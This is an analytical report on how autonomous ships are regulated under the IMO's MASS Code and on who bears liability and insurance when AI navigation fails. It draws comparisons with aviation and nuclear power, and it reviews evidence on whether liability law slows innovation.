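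### Coastal and port states

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives foreign ships a right of innocent passage through territorial waters. Coastal states may not impose their own design or manning rules on ships passing through, except to put generally accepted international rules into effect. It is unclear whether a voluntary code counts as generally accepted. The resolution that adopted the Code urges governments to help autonomous ships operate, provided they are satisfied that the ships comply and take any further measures needed in their own waters. Earlier in the session at which the Code was adopted, one state restated its right to regulate the entry of such ships.

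Autonomous ships also pose a problem because they have to film their surroundings continuously and may send the images to another country. Friedman (2026) points out in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that passage is no longer innocent if a ship gathers information that harms the coastal state's security.

A port state has more power because ships have no general right to enter a port. It can set conditions for entry, inspect ships and detain them.

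The Code lets a ship change its mode of operation during a voyage, so the owner could put a crew aboard for the waters of a state that refuses to allow uncrewed operation. Unless the crew board and leave by boat, as harbour pilots do, they stay for the whole trip, so one state's refusal can eliminate the savings on the entire route.

Seeking approvals in parallel saves time, but the ship still has to wait for the slowest one. Suppose four authorities each take six months on average, and their waiting times are independent and exponentially distributed, so most answers come fairly soon and a few take very long. The expected wait for the last answer is 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or 12.5 months. That is about half the 24 months the four would take one after another, but about twice as long as a single approval.

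### Nine years to a voluntary code

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee agreed in June 2017 to examine how its rules apply to autonomous ships, according to *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice*. From 2018, the safety, legal and facilitation committees each reviewed their own treaties, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). In the meantime, governments that wanted to run trials had only the IMO's *Interim Guidelines for MASS Trials*, which the safety committee approved in 2019.

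The timetable for the Code itself then slipped. In June 2023 the committee planned to adopt a voluntary version in the second half of 2024 and a binding one in the first half of 2026, according to a position paper by IACS (2023). By December 2024 it had moved the voluntary version to 2026 and planned for the binding one to enter into force in 2032, according to the paper's next edition, IACS (2026). Adoption of the binding version is now due by 1 July 2030, about four years later than planned in June 2023.

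The committee adopted the voluntary Code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. In the experience-building phase that comes next, governments and companies will report how the Code works in practice. The committee was supposed to design this phase in May but ran out of time and left the work to its next session. That session runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), so it has made no decisions as of 5 December. Its working group is due to draft the framework, a reporting template and a database specification, and to tell the IMO's specialist sub-committees what to review.

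Work on the binding text is scheduled for 2028, so if reporting starts in 2027, the drafters will have about a year of evidence from a small number of ships. According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), the experience-building phase doesn't have to finish before the binding code is adopted, and the code could enter into force on 1 January 2032 at the earliest. In May, several delegations called 2032 unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group agreed that the 2032 date was ambitious but kept it.

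The IMO's dates have slipped before, so 2032 is better read as the earliest likely date. Even if the IMO meets that date, 14 and a half years will have passed since the committee took up the subject.

### Goals instead of specifications

Older ship safety rules often prescribe equipment, such as a certain number of lifeboats. The technical part of the MASS Code instead starts with goals, then sets functional requirements under them, and expected performances under those. For example, one goal is to provide for safe navigation. One functional requirement under it is that the system must be able to act under the collision regulations to prevent collisions. One expected performance is that decisions to change course or speed should be timely.

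This method lets the Code cover technology not yet invented, and one of the drafters' stated objectives was to avoid unintended barriers to new technology. But someone has to decide what "timely" means, because the Code sets no minimum passing distance or detection range. The general benchmark is the safety expected of a conventional ship, and the owner and the flag state agree on how to measure it.

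The gap is wider for learned systems. The Code's chapter on software says that software should be transparent, explainable, free from unintended bias and tested throughout its life, but it does not mention machine learning. It has no equivalent of the data and training steps in ED-324, aviation's draft standard. Two flag states could therefore both apply the Code correctly while one required thousands of hours at sea and the other a simulator report.

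Goal-based rules also need expert regulators. Some delegations warned in May that many developing countries lack the technical staff to oversee such ships. These countries will probably rely on classification societies, whose rules may become the standard ships must meet in practice. That would make approvals more uniform, but the uniformity would come mostly from private bodies.

The Code applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tons or more on international voyages, but not to passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft or warships. Governments may extend it to smaller vessels as far as practicable. Even an eligible ship is covered only if its flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient, so two flag states could disagree about whether the container ship in the example is a MASS.

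### A human master for an autonomous ship

Every ship under the Code must have a human master, who is responsible for it in all modes of operation and has the means to intervene. The master may be ashore if nobody is aboard. Command can pass between masters during a voyage, but only one may hold it at a time. The rule follows from the law of the sea, which requires each ship to be in the charge of a qualified master and officers.

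Friedman, who worked from an advanced draft, sees a contradiction in the Code. The Code defines a process as autonomous if it determines its own actions without human intervention, but also requires that people be able to supervise and override it. Friedman therefore doubts that any function can be completely autonomous in practice.

The two provisions conflict less than they appear to. The definition covers single functions under specified conditions, while the oversight rule covers the people responsible for the ship. Under supervised operation, a system can choose a course by itself while a navigator stands ready to overrule it. Friedman also reads the manning rules as calling for staff on board, but the adopted text allows the manning document to assign a role to someone ashore.

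The criticism holds for unattended ships. Crew and remote operators must always be able and prepared to take over, with ample time and enough information to understand the situation, so they have to follow the ship in real time or close to it. It is unclear how many ships one person can be ready for, and the Code leaves the number to the flag state. Rio Tinto's controllers each look after about 25 trucks, but a truck can stop where it is, unlike a ship in a busy strait.

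Such a limit has a safety rationale, since nobody has shown that a ship can handle everything it might meet at sea on its own. It also caps the savings, because until the rule changes, owners can do no more than share navigators among ships.

### The Yara Birkeland

The best-known autonomous ship project, the Yara Birkeland, faces almost none of the fragmentation described so far. The electric container ship, owned by the Norwegian fertiliser company Yara, sails 11 nautical miles from a factory at Herøya to the port of Brevik. Norway is therefore flag state, coastal state and port state at once, and the MASS Code doesn't apply to the voyage, so any delay must have other causes.

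| Step | Plan announced in 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Service with a crew | Second half of 2018 | Spring 2022 |
| Remote operation | 2019 | Trial of moving the chief engineer's job ashore from 2024; navigator still aboard in June 2026 |
| Autonomous operation | From 2020 | Supervised autonomous voyage in March 2023; no final approval by June 2026 |

The 2017 dates come from Kongsberg, the Norwegian company that supplies the ship's control systems. Before the pandemic stopped the project in 2020, completion had already moved to 2020 and autonomy to 2022 (Maritime Business World, 2020). In 2021 Kongsberg announced the start of a two-year test period that would end with certification as an autonomous ship. Yara later said it planned to finish at the end of 2024, then in April 2024 postponed this to early 2026.

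The Yara Birkeland's crew has meanwhile fallen from five to three. Kongsberg expected it to reach two once the technician moved ashore, with people remaining on the bridge to comply with the law. In 2024 DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority approved the technician's move in principle, and a test period followed on the ship and two electric barges, Marit and Therese. Kongsberg expected full approval later that year. Moving the navigator off the ship still requires permission.

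Yara attributes the delay to both technology and regulation. Knut Midtsian, its interface manager for the ship, said that robust technical solutions had taken longer than expected to develop, and that regulation was difficult because no rules existed. The ship was due to sail autonomously in 2020 and was still not doing so by mid-2026, a delay of about six years. It entered service about three and a half years late, mostly because of construction, equipment and the pandemic. Approval can therefore account for at most about two and a half years of the delay, unless it also held up the building of the ship.

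Technical work also accounts for some of the two and a half years. In April 2024 the ship could leave the quay, cross and dock by itself, but the crew still moored it by hand. Tests had not yet started on the AI system that interprets the surroundings and steers the ship, so the regulator can't have been holding up its approval. The engineer's move ashore is a better example of regulatory delay, because the job already consisted largely of watching monitors and the remaining step was mainly to prove that it could be done from a distance.

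Ship Technology quotes a third explanation from Kongsberg's An-Magritt Ryste, who mainly blamed the delays on a "conservative" shipping industry. Kongsberg sells the equipment, so it has an interest in not blaming the engineers.

The route also produces evidence slowly. In its first two years the ship made 175 voyages of about an hour each. Even if the system had controlled every voyage without a dangerous failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as one every 58 hours under the 3/n rule. No authority could approve an uncrewed ship on that record alone, so authorities have to rely on engineering analysis, with few precedents for this kind of ship. The SINTEF researchers describe both the technology and the regulations as immature.

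### How the EU's AI Act reaches ships, aircraft and trains

Lawmakers can try to limit fragmentation by fitting new AI duties into existing approvals, as the EU's AI Act does for transport. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, good training data, record-keeping and human oversight. These apply directly to products such as lifts and medical devices. For marine equipment, railways and civil aviation, the Act instead amended each sector's existing law, so that the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components under that law.

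EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 addresses this duty for aviation. Railways would meet it through the EU's law on rail interoperability, and ships through the marine equipment directive. That directive covers equipment on ships flying an EU country's flag, so the Liberian-flagged ship in the example would fall outside it even if it called at Rotterdam every week.

This arrangement helps operators because they deal with an authority they already know and need no separate AI certificate. But each sector has to turn the same general requirements into technical rules at its own speed, and until it does, the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to AI on a ship's bridge or in a train's cab. Common technical rules may not speed up adoption either, as Europe's long effort to install a single train control system suggests.

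The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. For listed uses, which include safety components in electricity supply, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed the delay largely because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready, a problem aviation shares.

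The postponement changes little in practice for ships, aircraft and trains, because their duties will come from sector rules that have no fixed date. It matters more to power companies, possibly including nuclear plant operators, because the first date could apply to their safety components.

### What fragmentation costs

It is hard to show that dividing authority is itself expensive, because heavily regulated industries differ from others in many ways. The best evidence comes from the United States. *Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2025) uses the full text of the Federal Register, the daily publication of federal agencies' rules and notices.

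They used software to sort the text into topics, then measured how widely each topic was spread across agencies. A standard index for this is one minus the sum of each agency's squared share of the text. The index is 0 if a single agency writes everything on a topic and 0.75 if four agencies write equal amounts. They then calculated a score for each company by weighting the topics by how much they matter to it, judging by its annual report. Two companies facing the same volume of rules can therefore have different scores if one deals with a single agency and the other with five.

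Companies with more fragmented regulation had higher costs and lower productivity, profitability and growth. Fragmentation also discouraged new firms from entering an industry and made small firms more likely to leave. Part of the effect came from duplicate requirements across agencies, but more came from inconsistent ones.

The finding about inconsistency applies well to shipping. Sending one safety case to four flag states takes an owner some extra time, but if each state requires different evidence, the owner has to run four test programmes. The MASS Code's open-ended goals make such differences more likely, at least until classification societies and flag states agree on common methods. The effect on small firms also applies, since a start-up that makes navigation software has fewer people than Kongsberg or HD Hyundai to answer four sets of questions.

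The study has limits as evidence here. It covers American companies and federal agencies, which answer to one president and one Congress, while flag states answer to no common authority. It measures what companies lose, but not the accidents that overlapping agencies may have prevented or how quickly companies adopt a technology. It supports the claim that fragmentation slows firms down, but does not estimate how many years it delays adoption on ships.

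### Why several regulators may be better than one

The usual defence of overlapping authority is that a second reviewer catches what the first missed. Suppose each reviewer finds a dangerous flaw 80% of the time, wrongly rejects a sound design 5% of the time, and can block the ship alone.

| Independent reviewers | Dangerous flaw gets through | Sound design rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
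| 2 | 4% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 23% |

The numbers are invented, but it is common for a second reviewer to help a great deal and for a fifth to be mostly a hindrance.

Multiple approvals protect against error only to the extent that the reviews are independent. Other aviation authorities relied on the FAA's review of the 737 MAX, so its error spread to them. In shipping, if four flag states accept a report from the same classification society, the owner gets four certificates based on one review. The owner still has to do the paperwork for four approvals, but the ship gets little of the protection that independent reviews would provide.

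Many of the approvals for the Liberian ship also check different things. The manning decision is about people and the port's decision is about the harbour, so neither review is likely to reveal a badly trained network. Redundancy justifies a second review of the navigation system, but not making a control room get the same watchkeeping plan approved by four governments.

Divided authority is easier to defend when nobody knows what the rules should be, because one country can try something while the others watch. Norway's supervised voyages began three years before the MASS Code existed, and Japan put Genbu into service four months before the IMO adopted the code. A single world regulator with the IMO's timetable might have made both countries wait. If one of these trials had gone badly, the damage would have stayed in one country's waters, although a serious collision would probably have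 frightened regulators everywhere.

Local trials help other countries only if they can use the results. In 2026, Japan, Korea, Norway and the industry group One Sea sent the committee proposals for how the experience-building phase should work, and Japan and One Sea asked for standardised reporting. Without a common format, near misses in Norway and Japan can't be counted together.

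## Liability and insurance: who pays when an AI system is wrong

A shipowner who has every approval still has to decide whether the system is worth buying. The owner can estimate savings on fuel and wages fairly easily, but what an accident would cost the owner is harder to estimate because courts have hardly begun to decide who pays when a software error causes one.

### The operator's choice as a formula

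An operator with only its own accounts in mind should adopt a system if

S > ΔL + ΔP + U

S is the yearly saving after paying for the system. ΔL is the change in the liability the operator expects to pay from its own funds each year, and ΔP is the change in its insurance premium. U is the cost of not knowing who will be liable for an accident, including legal advice, longer contract negotiations and money held in reserve.

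The liability term depends on the yearly chance of an accident (p), the size of the loss (D) and the share of that loss the operator ends up paying itself (s). With 0 for the present and 1 for the new system,

ΔL = D(p₁s₁ − p₀s₀)

Suppose a serious accident costs $20 million in all, and a navigation system cuts the chance of one from 0.5% to 0.3% a year and saves $90,000 a year in fuel and overtime. These numbers are invented.

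| | No system | System, same share | System, higher share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an accident | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Operator's share of the loss | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Operator's expected liability | $10,000 | $6,000 | $36,000 |
| Change in liability (ΔL) | | −$4,000 | +$26,000 |
| Added premium (ΔP) | | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Uncertainty (U) | | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total added cost | | $76,000 | $106,000 |
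| Decision at a saving of $90,000 | | Adopt | Reject |

The system would prevent two in five accidents and cut the total expected loss across all parties from $100,000 to $60,000 a year. In the last column, the operator still turns it down because its own share of each loss is now six times as large.

In this example, the operator rejects the system if its own share rises above one third. At a share of 60%, it would accept only if the chance of an accident fell by two thirds, to one in 600 a year. More generally, the operator's liability grows whenever its share rises by a larger factor than the accident risk falls.

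An insurer with no claims record for an AI system has to guess the risk and will probably guess high, so the premium could rise even if the system is safer. The operator's share of losses could also rise, either because it loses a legal defence that covers human mistakes or because its supplier disclaims responsibility for errors in the contract. An insurer could also exclude the new risk from the policy.

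### One collision and its possible payers

The 5,000-gross-ton container ship that sails between the Netherlands and Britain under the Liberian flag now has its approvals. One night off the Dutch coast, its neural network mistakes the lights of a small coaster for lights on shore. The ship holds its course, a navigator in the control room notices too late, and the ships collide. The coaster needs $8 million of repairs and the container ship $2 million, and two of the coaster's sailors are hurt.

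**The owner** is the obvious target. IMO treaties already impose strict liability for oil pollution, wreck removal and some injuries to passengers. Most other claims require proof of fault, though the fault need not be the owner's own. An owner also answers for the negligence of employees and others working on its behalf, which lawyers call vicarious liability. A treaty of 1910 governs collisions and divides the loss according to the fault of each vessel. Before any cap on liability, the repair bills could fall in three ways:

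| What the court finds | Container ship's owner bears | Coaster's owner bears |
|---|---|---|
| Only the container ship was at fault | $10 million | Nothing |
| Both were at fault, in proportions nobody can establish | $5 million | $5 million |
| Neither was at fault, or the cause is unknown | $2 million | $8 million |

Software makes it hard to predict whether a court will find fault, which normally means that somebody could and should have acted differently. The navigator was supervising from shore, so a court would probably treat failing to intervene in time as negligence. But the navigator has an excuse if the system sent an incomplete picture or the link was slow. If the flag state had authorised the ship to sail unattended on that stretch, perhaps nobody did anything wrong.

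The Comité Maritime International, an association that works to make maritime law uniform, has studied these questions for the IMO. It told the IMO's Legal Committee that the legal position could change several times in one voyage, as control passes between people and software (Comité Maritime International, 2024). In its *Report of the CMI IWG Sub-Group on MASS and Collisions* (2025), a small group of maritime lawyers applied the 1910 treaty to such cases. They saw no reason why a programming error that nobody can identify shouldn't lead to the equal split in the second row. They also noted that, under another article, each party bears its own losses if the cause is unknown. The owner's bill for the same bug could therefore be $5 million or $2 million.

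Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the master remains responsible even when ashore. The master may face prosecution or lose a licence, but few masters could pay $8 million. For the coaster's owner, the master's negligence matters mainly because the container ship's owner is liable for it.

**The remote operator** probably has the same legal position as an officer on the bridge. An owner who hires a separate company to run the control room should remain liable, because otherwise owners could contract out of liability for navigation altogether. The owner may be able to recover money from that company, depending on their contract. The shipping association BIMCO adopted a standard contract for managing autonomous ships in 2024, which the International Union of Marine Insurance (IUMI) describes in its *Policy Agenda* (2026). Liability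 for a failed satellite link is harder to assign, because an owner can seldom foresee the failure. Some of the Comité's lawyers thought such failures could account for many collisions of autonomous ships.

**The software supplier** wrote the code that failed, but the owner is usually not liable for the supplier's mistakes. The coaster's owner would have to sue the supplier separately, prove a defect or carelessness, and show that it caused the collision. Hundreds of developers may have worked on the system years earlier, and the time limit for a claim may have passed. Claimants can already sue equipment makers after collisions between ordinary ships, but the Comité's lawyers found that they rarely do.

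**The classification society** approved the system, but past cases suggest that a claim against it is unlikely to succeed. In 1995 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected a cargo owner's claim against the society now known as ClassNK. One of its surveyors had let a cracked ship, the Nicholas H, sail with temporary repairs, and it sank. The court found that the society owed the cargo owner no duty of care, partly because such a duty would disrupt how the shipping industry divides risk.

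The container ship's owner is therefore likely to pay if the coaster's owner can prove fault. But if the fault lies in the software, the coaster's owner may recover nothing. Uncertainty about AI liability can therefore harm victims as well as adopters.

### Limitation and seaworthiness

Even a shipowner who is fully at fault rarely pays for all the damage. A treaty on limitation of liability lets owners cap their total liability for one incident according to the ship's size, and most large shipping nations apply some version of it. Under the current version, the limit on property claims against a ship of 5,000 gross tons is about 3.3 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or roughly $4.5 million. In the first row of the collision table, the owner at fault would pay the coaster's owner $4.5 million, leaving $3.5 million of the loss unpaid. Injured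 sailors' claims are paid from a separate, larger fund.

An owner loses the cap on its liability only if it personally meant to cause the loss, or personally acted recklessly and knew that such a loss would probably follow. This standard is hard to meet, though an owner who kept using a navigation system after several reports of the same error would come closer to meeting it.

The cap covers owners, charterers, managers, operators and the people whose acts they are liable for, but not software suppliers, shipyards or classification societies. The coaster's owner would therefore have a reason to seek the missing $3.5 million from the supplier. A supplier that foresees this will raise its price or insist that the shipowner reimburse it for such claims.

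Liability limits also differ by country. After the container ship Dali lost power and destroyed Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in March 2024, its owner and manager asked a US court to cap their liability at about $44 million, under a law that bases the limit on the damaged ship's value. The ship's insurers have since reserved more than $2.8 billion for the claim (Rosanes, 2026, *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory*), so they evidently don't expect the cap to hold.

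Claims for the cargo aboard the container ship follow different rules, under which replacing a person with software could directly raise the owner's share. The Hague and Hague-Visby Rules, which govern most sea cargo, require a carrier to exercise due diligence to make the ship seaworthy before and at the start of the voyage. Seaworthiness includes a competent crew and a sound hull. A carrier that has exercised due diligence can rely on a list of defences, including the nautical fault exception, which excuses it when the master or crew make a mistake in navigating the ship.

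If an officer on the bridge had misread the coaster's lights, the carrier could probably have refused to pay for ruined cargo. But the network already had this weakness when the ship left port, so a cargo owner could argue that the ship was unseaworthy. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court similarly held that an ordinary container ship, the CMA CGM Libra, was unseaworthy because its officers had prepared a defective passage plan before departure.

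Carey (2026), in *Carriage of Goods and Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, concludes that the existing rules can cover autonomous ships, though imperfectly. Seaworthiness would extend to the control room, including its security and the competence of its operators. Carey finds the nautical fault exception and the treatment of software errors uncertain, and suggests that carriers settle these points in their bills of lading, the documents that record the terms of carriage. That could restore a defence against cargo owners, but it wouldn't affect the coaster's owner, who has no contract with the carrier.

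### Airlines and nuclear plants

Aviation and nuclear power settled much of the question of who pays long before AI arrived.

| | Ship collisions | International air passengers | Nuclear accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | Owner of the ship at fault | The airline | The plant's operator alone |
| Must the victim prove fault? | Yes | No | No |
| Cap | By ship's size | None overall | In most countries |
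| Can the victim sue the supplier? | Yes, with no cap under shipping law | Yes | Generally not |

The Montreal Convention of 1999 makes an airline strictly liable for a passenger's death or injury in an accident on an international flight, up to 151,880 special drawing rights, or roughly $200,000. Above that limit, the airline must pay for proven losses unless it shows that it was not negligent or that somebody else was solely to blame. If a learned landing system caused the accident, the airline would still be strictly liable up to the limit. For losses above it, the airline could try to show that the manufacturer was solely to blame, and if it succeeded, the passenger or their family would have to seek the rest from the manufacturer. The convention does not cover people on the ground.

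The Paris and Vienna conventions on nuclear liability make the operator strictly and exclusively liable, an arrangement known as channelling. The operator must hold insurance, and most countries cap its liability. If faulty shutdown software contributed to a release of radiation, people nearby would claim from the operator and could not sue the software company. The operator could recover from that company only in narrow cases, such as when their contract expressly allowed it. The United States reaches much the same result by making the operator's insurance cover whoever is legally liable. Each large reactor carries $500 million of cover, and the industry would jointly fund a second layer, bringing the total to about $16 billion.

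Governments adopted these rules in the 1950s and 1960s partly because suppliers would not enter the business while one accident could bankrupt them. In the adoption formula, if the operator pays for everything up to the cap both before and after adoption, its share doesn't change, and a system that lowers the accident risk lowers its expected liability. So liability to the public does little to explain slow adoption of AI in reactors. It explains more in shipping, where the owner's share depends on what went wrong.

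Channelling liability to the operator means that victims cannot sue the supplier. The supplier then has less reason to be careful, so the operator and the regulator have to check its work more closely.

### The clubs agree to insure autonomous ships together

Most shipowners insure their liabilities to others through protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which are mutual insurers that the shipowners own. Twelve of these clubs form the International Group, which covers most of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

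According to West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2026/27*, each club pays the first $10 million of a claim itself, and the Group's members share the next $90 million. Reinsurers cover the next $2.25 billion through the main programme and a further $1 billion through a last layer, which brings the total, including the clubs' $100 million, to $3.35 billion. If a claim went beyond the available reinsurance, the clubs could have to ask their own members for more money. The Dali claim has used up the reinsurance limit that applied to it and is the first to reach the last layer. One reinsurer initially declined to pay $180 million, and the clubs advanced the money until it agreed.

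In July 2026 the International Group confirmed that claims arising from autonomous ships are eligible for this pool at every level of autonomy, including uncrewed ships. Owners of autonomous ships can therefore get the same limits as owners of crewed ships. Stephenson Harwood's *De risking MASS*, a law firm's guide to the decision, quotes the insurer Gard saying that cover for remotely operated ships has the same scope and limit as for crewed ones. Collision damage is covered even if a system error or a control-room mistake caused it. Damage from a collision caused by a cyberattack is also covered, subject to each club's rules.

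The decision leaves several risks outside:

- The control room as a workplace. If an operator is hurt there or fire damages the servers, the owner needs ordinary employer's, premises or property insurance. The clubs do not treat the staff as seafarers.
- The owner's own losses from a cyberattack, such as lost data or days out of service.
- The software supplier's own liability, which needs a separate policy.
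- War and terrorism, which the clubs exclude for crewed ships as well.

Shipping Telegraph's *New insurance pathway opens by P&I clubs for autonomous vessels* quotes the chair of the Group's committee on autonomous vessels, who said that established mutual principles can accommodate autonomous operations. Clubs are still not obliged to accept any particular ship. Stephenson Harwood expects underwriters to ask for trial results, control room staffing plans and certificates under the MASS Code, even though the Code is voluntary. This caution makes sense for a mutual, because the owners of crewed ships now help pay for accidents involving autonomous ones. They joined this arrangement in the same year that the pool's reinsurance met its largest claim.

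Pooling would bring the owner's share of the loss in the worked example back towards 10% and replace the remaining risk with a premium. With the figures in the table, the owner would then adopt the system.

The timing suggests insurance added little delay of its own. The Group set up a work stream on autonomous vessels in 2018 and announced its decision about two months after the IMO adopted the Code. The clubs seem to have needed agreed safety rules before they would share the risk, so the nine years the Code took also delayed the insurance.

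### What the IMO's Legal Committee has still to settle

The pool pays only when someone is liable, so it doesn't help the coaster's owner if no one is. The MASS Code doesn't specify who is liable either. *International Group confirms pooling arrangements for autonomous vessels* (2026), by the law firm Hill Dickinson, lists accidents involving both human input and autonomous systems as an open question.

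That question belongs to the IMO's Legal Committee, which has mostly been revising its timetable. IMO's *Legal Committee, 112th session (LEG 112)* (2025) records that the committee changed its road map on autonomous ships to match the safety committee's later dates. In April 2026 it revised the road map again and rejected as premature a proposal to set up a working group at its next session, according to LISCR (2026), the company that runs Liberia's ship registry.

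The committee has made some progress on control rooms. A flag state must be able to enforce its rules on a control room that may be in another country. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* notes support for following the International Safety Management Code, under which flag states already certify shipping companies' shore offices.

The Comité Maritime International has set out the main options for liability without recommending one. Leaving the law unchanged is easiest, but victims would get different results in different courts, and sometimes no compensation. Strict liability for the owners of autonomous ships is clearest, but it would be unfair in some collisions, such as when a crewed ship suddenly turns in front of an autonomous one that is correctly holding its course. An exception for the other ship's negligence could handle that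 case. The Comité also points out that owners might conceal that a ship was sailing autonomously when it crashed.

There are several ways to stretch fault between these two. Courts could presume that the owner was at fault unless it proved otherwise, or treat a defective navigation system as a fault of the vessel. The 1910 treaty refers to the fault of a vessel, not of a person, so the second approach may only require reinterpreting the existing text. A law that automatically presumed an autonomous ship to be at fault would violate the treaty, although a judge may still infer fault from a ship's strange behaviour. Strict liability would require governments to amend the treaty.

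A new rule would also have to define which ships it covers. A ship may sail autonomously at sea and under manual control in port. A rule for "autonomous ships" would therefore be too broad, because it would also cover manual operation, while a rule for autonomous operation would treat identical manoeuvres differently depending on whether the ship was under manual control.

In the Comité's wider review of the 1910 treaty, IUMI, which represents marine insurers, opposed compulsory insurance for collisions and a right for victims to claim directly from insurers. Neither measure appeared in the discussion documents after a conference in Tokyo in May 2025, but IUMI still worries that the group working on autonomous ships could bring them back. Both measures would help the coaster's owner collect from a liable shipowner, but neither would make a shipowner liable who otherwise would not be.

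### The EU's new rules for defective software

European law is about to make software suppliers easier to sue, though mostly for injuries to people. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in September 2025 to replace the country's 1989 Product Liability Act. Until a country passes its own law, its courts will largely keep applying the old rules, because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties.

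The directive keeps its 1985 predecessor's strict liability for defective products. It now states that software is a product, whether it comes inside a machine, as a download or as an online service. Free software that developers supply outside any commercial activity is exempt. Three other changes bear on learned systems:

- A court can order the producer to disclose evidence. If the producer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
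- A court can also presume a defect, or the link between defect and harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.
- A producer stays responsible for defects that arise after the sale from its own updates, or from its failure to supply the updates needed for safety.

The two coaster sailors injured in the collision could use all of this against the maker of the navigation system if an EU country's law governs their claim. The coaster's owner could not, because only natural persons can claim and the directive excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, a category that includes nearly every ship, locomotive and mining truck. The directive also excludes nuclear accidents that international conventions cover.

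The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have reached further by covering claims based on fault, including claims by companies. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims between businesses therefore stay under 27 sets of national rules. The withdrawal may matter little for ship collisions, because the 1910 treaty already limits the use of legal presumptions.

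### Does liability slow innovation?

The usual example of liability crushing an industry is American light aircraft manufacturing. Manufacturers sold about 18,000 small planes in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Lawsuits multiplied over the same years, and because the planes last for decades, a manufacturer could be sued over one it had built in the 1930s. Cessna and Beech stopped making such planes. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which protects manufacturers from most claims over an aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once it is more than 18 years old.

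Lawsuits against a typical manufacturer fell from a high of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001. Cessna and Beech returned, and production rose. This is good evidence that liability had kept companies out of the market, but weaker evidence of how much of the collapse liability caused. High interest rates and a large stock of durable used planes also hurt sales, and production was still far below its old peak years later.

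Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year cut-off in the 1994 law to test whether owners and pilots take more care when they can't sue the manufacturer. A manufacturer can't redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so any change in accidents after the cut-off has to come from the people who fly and maintain it. The study followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003, with extra weight on those that had crashed. One comparison looked at 1994, when manufacturers stopped being liable for about 70% of the fleet at once. The other followed younger planes as they turned 18 in later years.

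Both showed the yearly chance of an accident falling by about 11%, from a base of 7.4 per 1,000 aircraft. That meant an estimated 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths a year. The effect disappeared in a test that treated the law as if Congress had passed it in 1987. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 showed a drop of about 15%, but it was too imprecise to rule out chance. The published article put the main effect at 13.6%, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post on Tabarrok's blog, Marginal Revolution.

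Part of the improvement came from less flying. Owners retired planes sooner and flew much less at night. Pilots also took more precautions, such as wearing seat belts and filing flight plans.

The study measures safety and offers no direct evidence about new technology. Its lesson for AI is that a shipowner would have less reason to keep the control room well staffed, or to stop using the system in fog, if the software supplier had to cover every collision. This incentive matters most in supervised operation, where safety depends on the operator's attention. Incentives matter much less for a victim such as the coaster, whose crew could do little to prevent the accident.

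Medical implants provide the clearest case of liability stopping innovation. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied what happened after Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients with failed implants sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Implants brought DuPont little revenue, and in a January 1993 letter, reprinted in the paper, it told customers that it was changing its supply policy because the costs of supplying them had become unpredictable and excessive. Other suppliers also withdrew.

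Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out the jaw and breast implants involved in the lawsuits. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990, after which implant patents fell by 36% relative to the other devices. American companies also fell behind foreign ones, which could buy materials from suppliers abroad, so a general loss of interest in implants cannot fully explain the decline. Polymer patents did not fall, even at DuPont. Congress exempted material suppliers in 1998, and implant patents recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year.

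A navigation system also depends on chips, satellite links and AI models that companies sell to every industry. Shipping brings those companies little revenue, and a collision could expose them to a claim without the cap that limits the shipowner's liability. If a navigation start-up went bankrupt after an accident, claimants would look for a richer defendant, as Vitek's patients did. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where the same thing could happen.

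Lawsuits against a product's own maker do less damage. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. During major litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, defendants were about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the affected category. Competitors in that category slowed down less. Applications recovered soon after the cases ended, other categories were unaffected, and the companies kept filing patents at the same rate. Their later devices were less likely to be involved in deaths and injuries.

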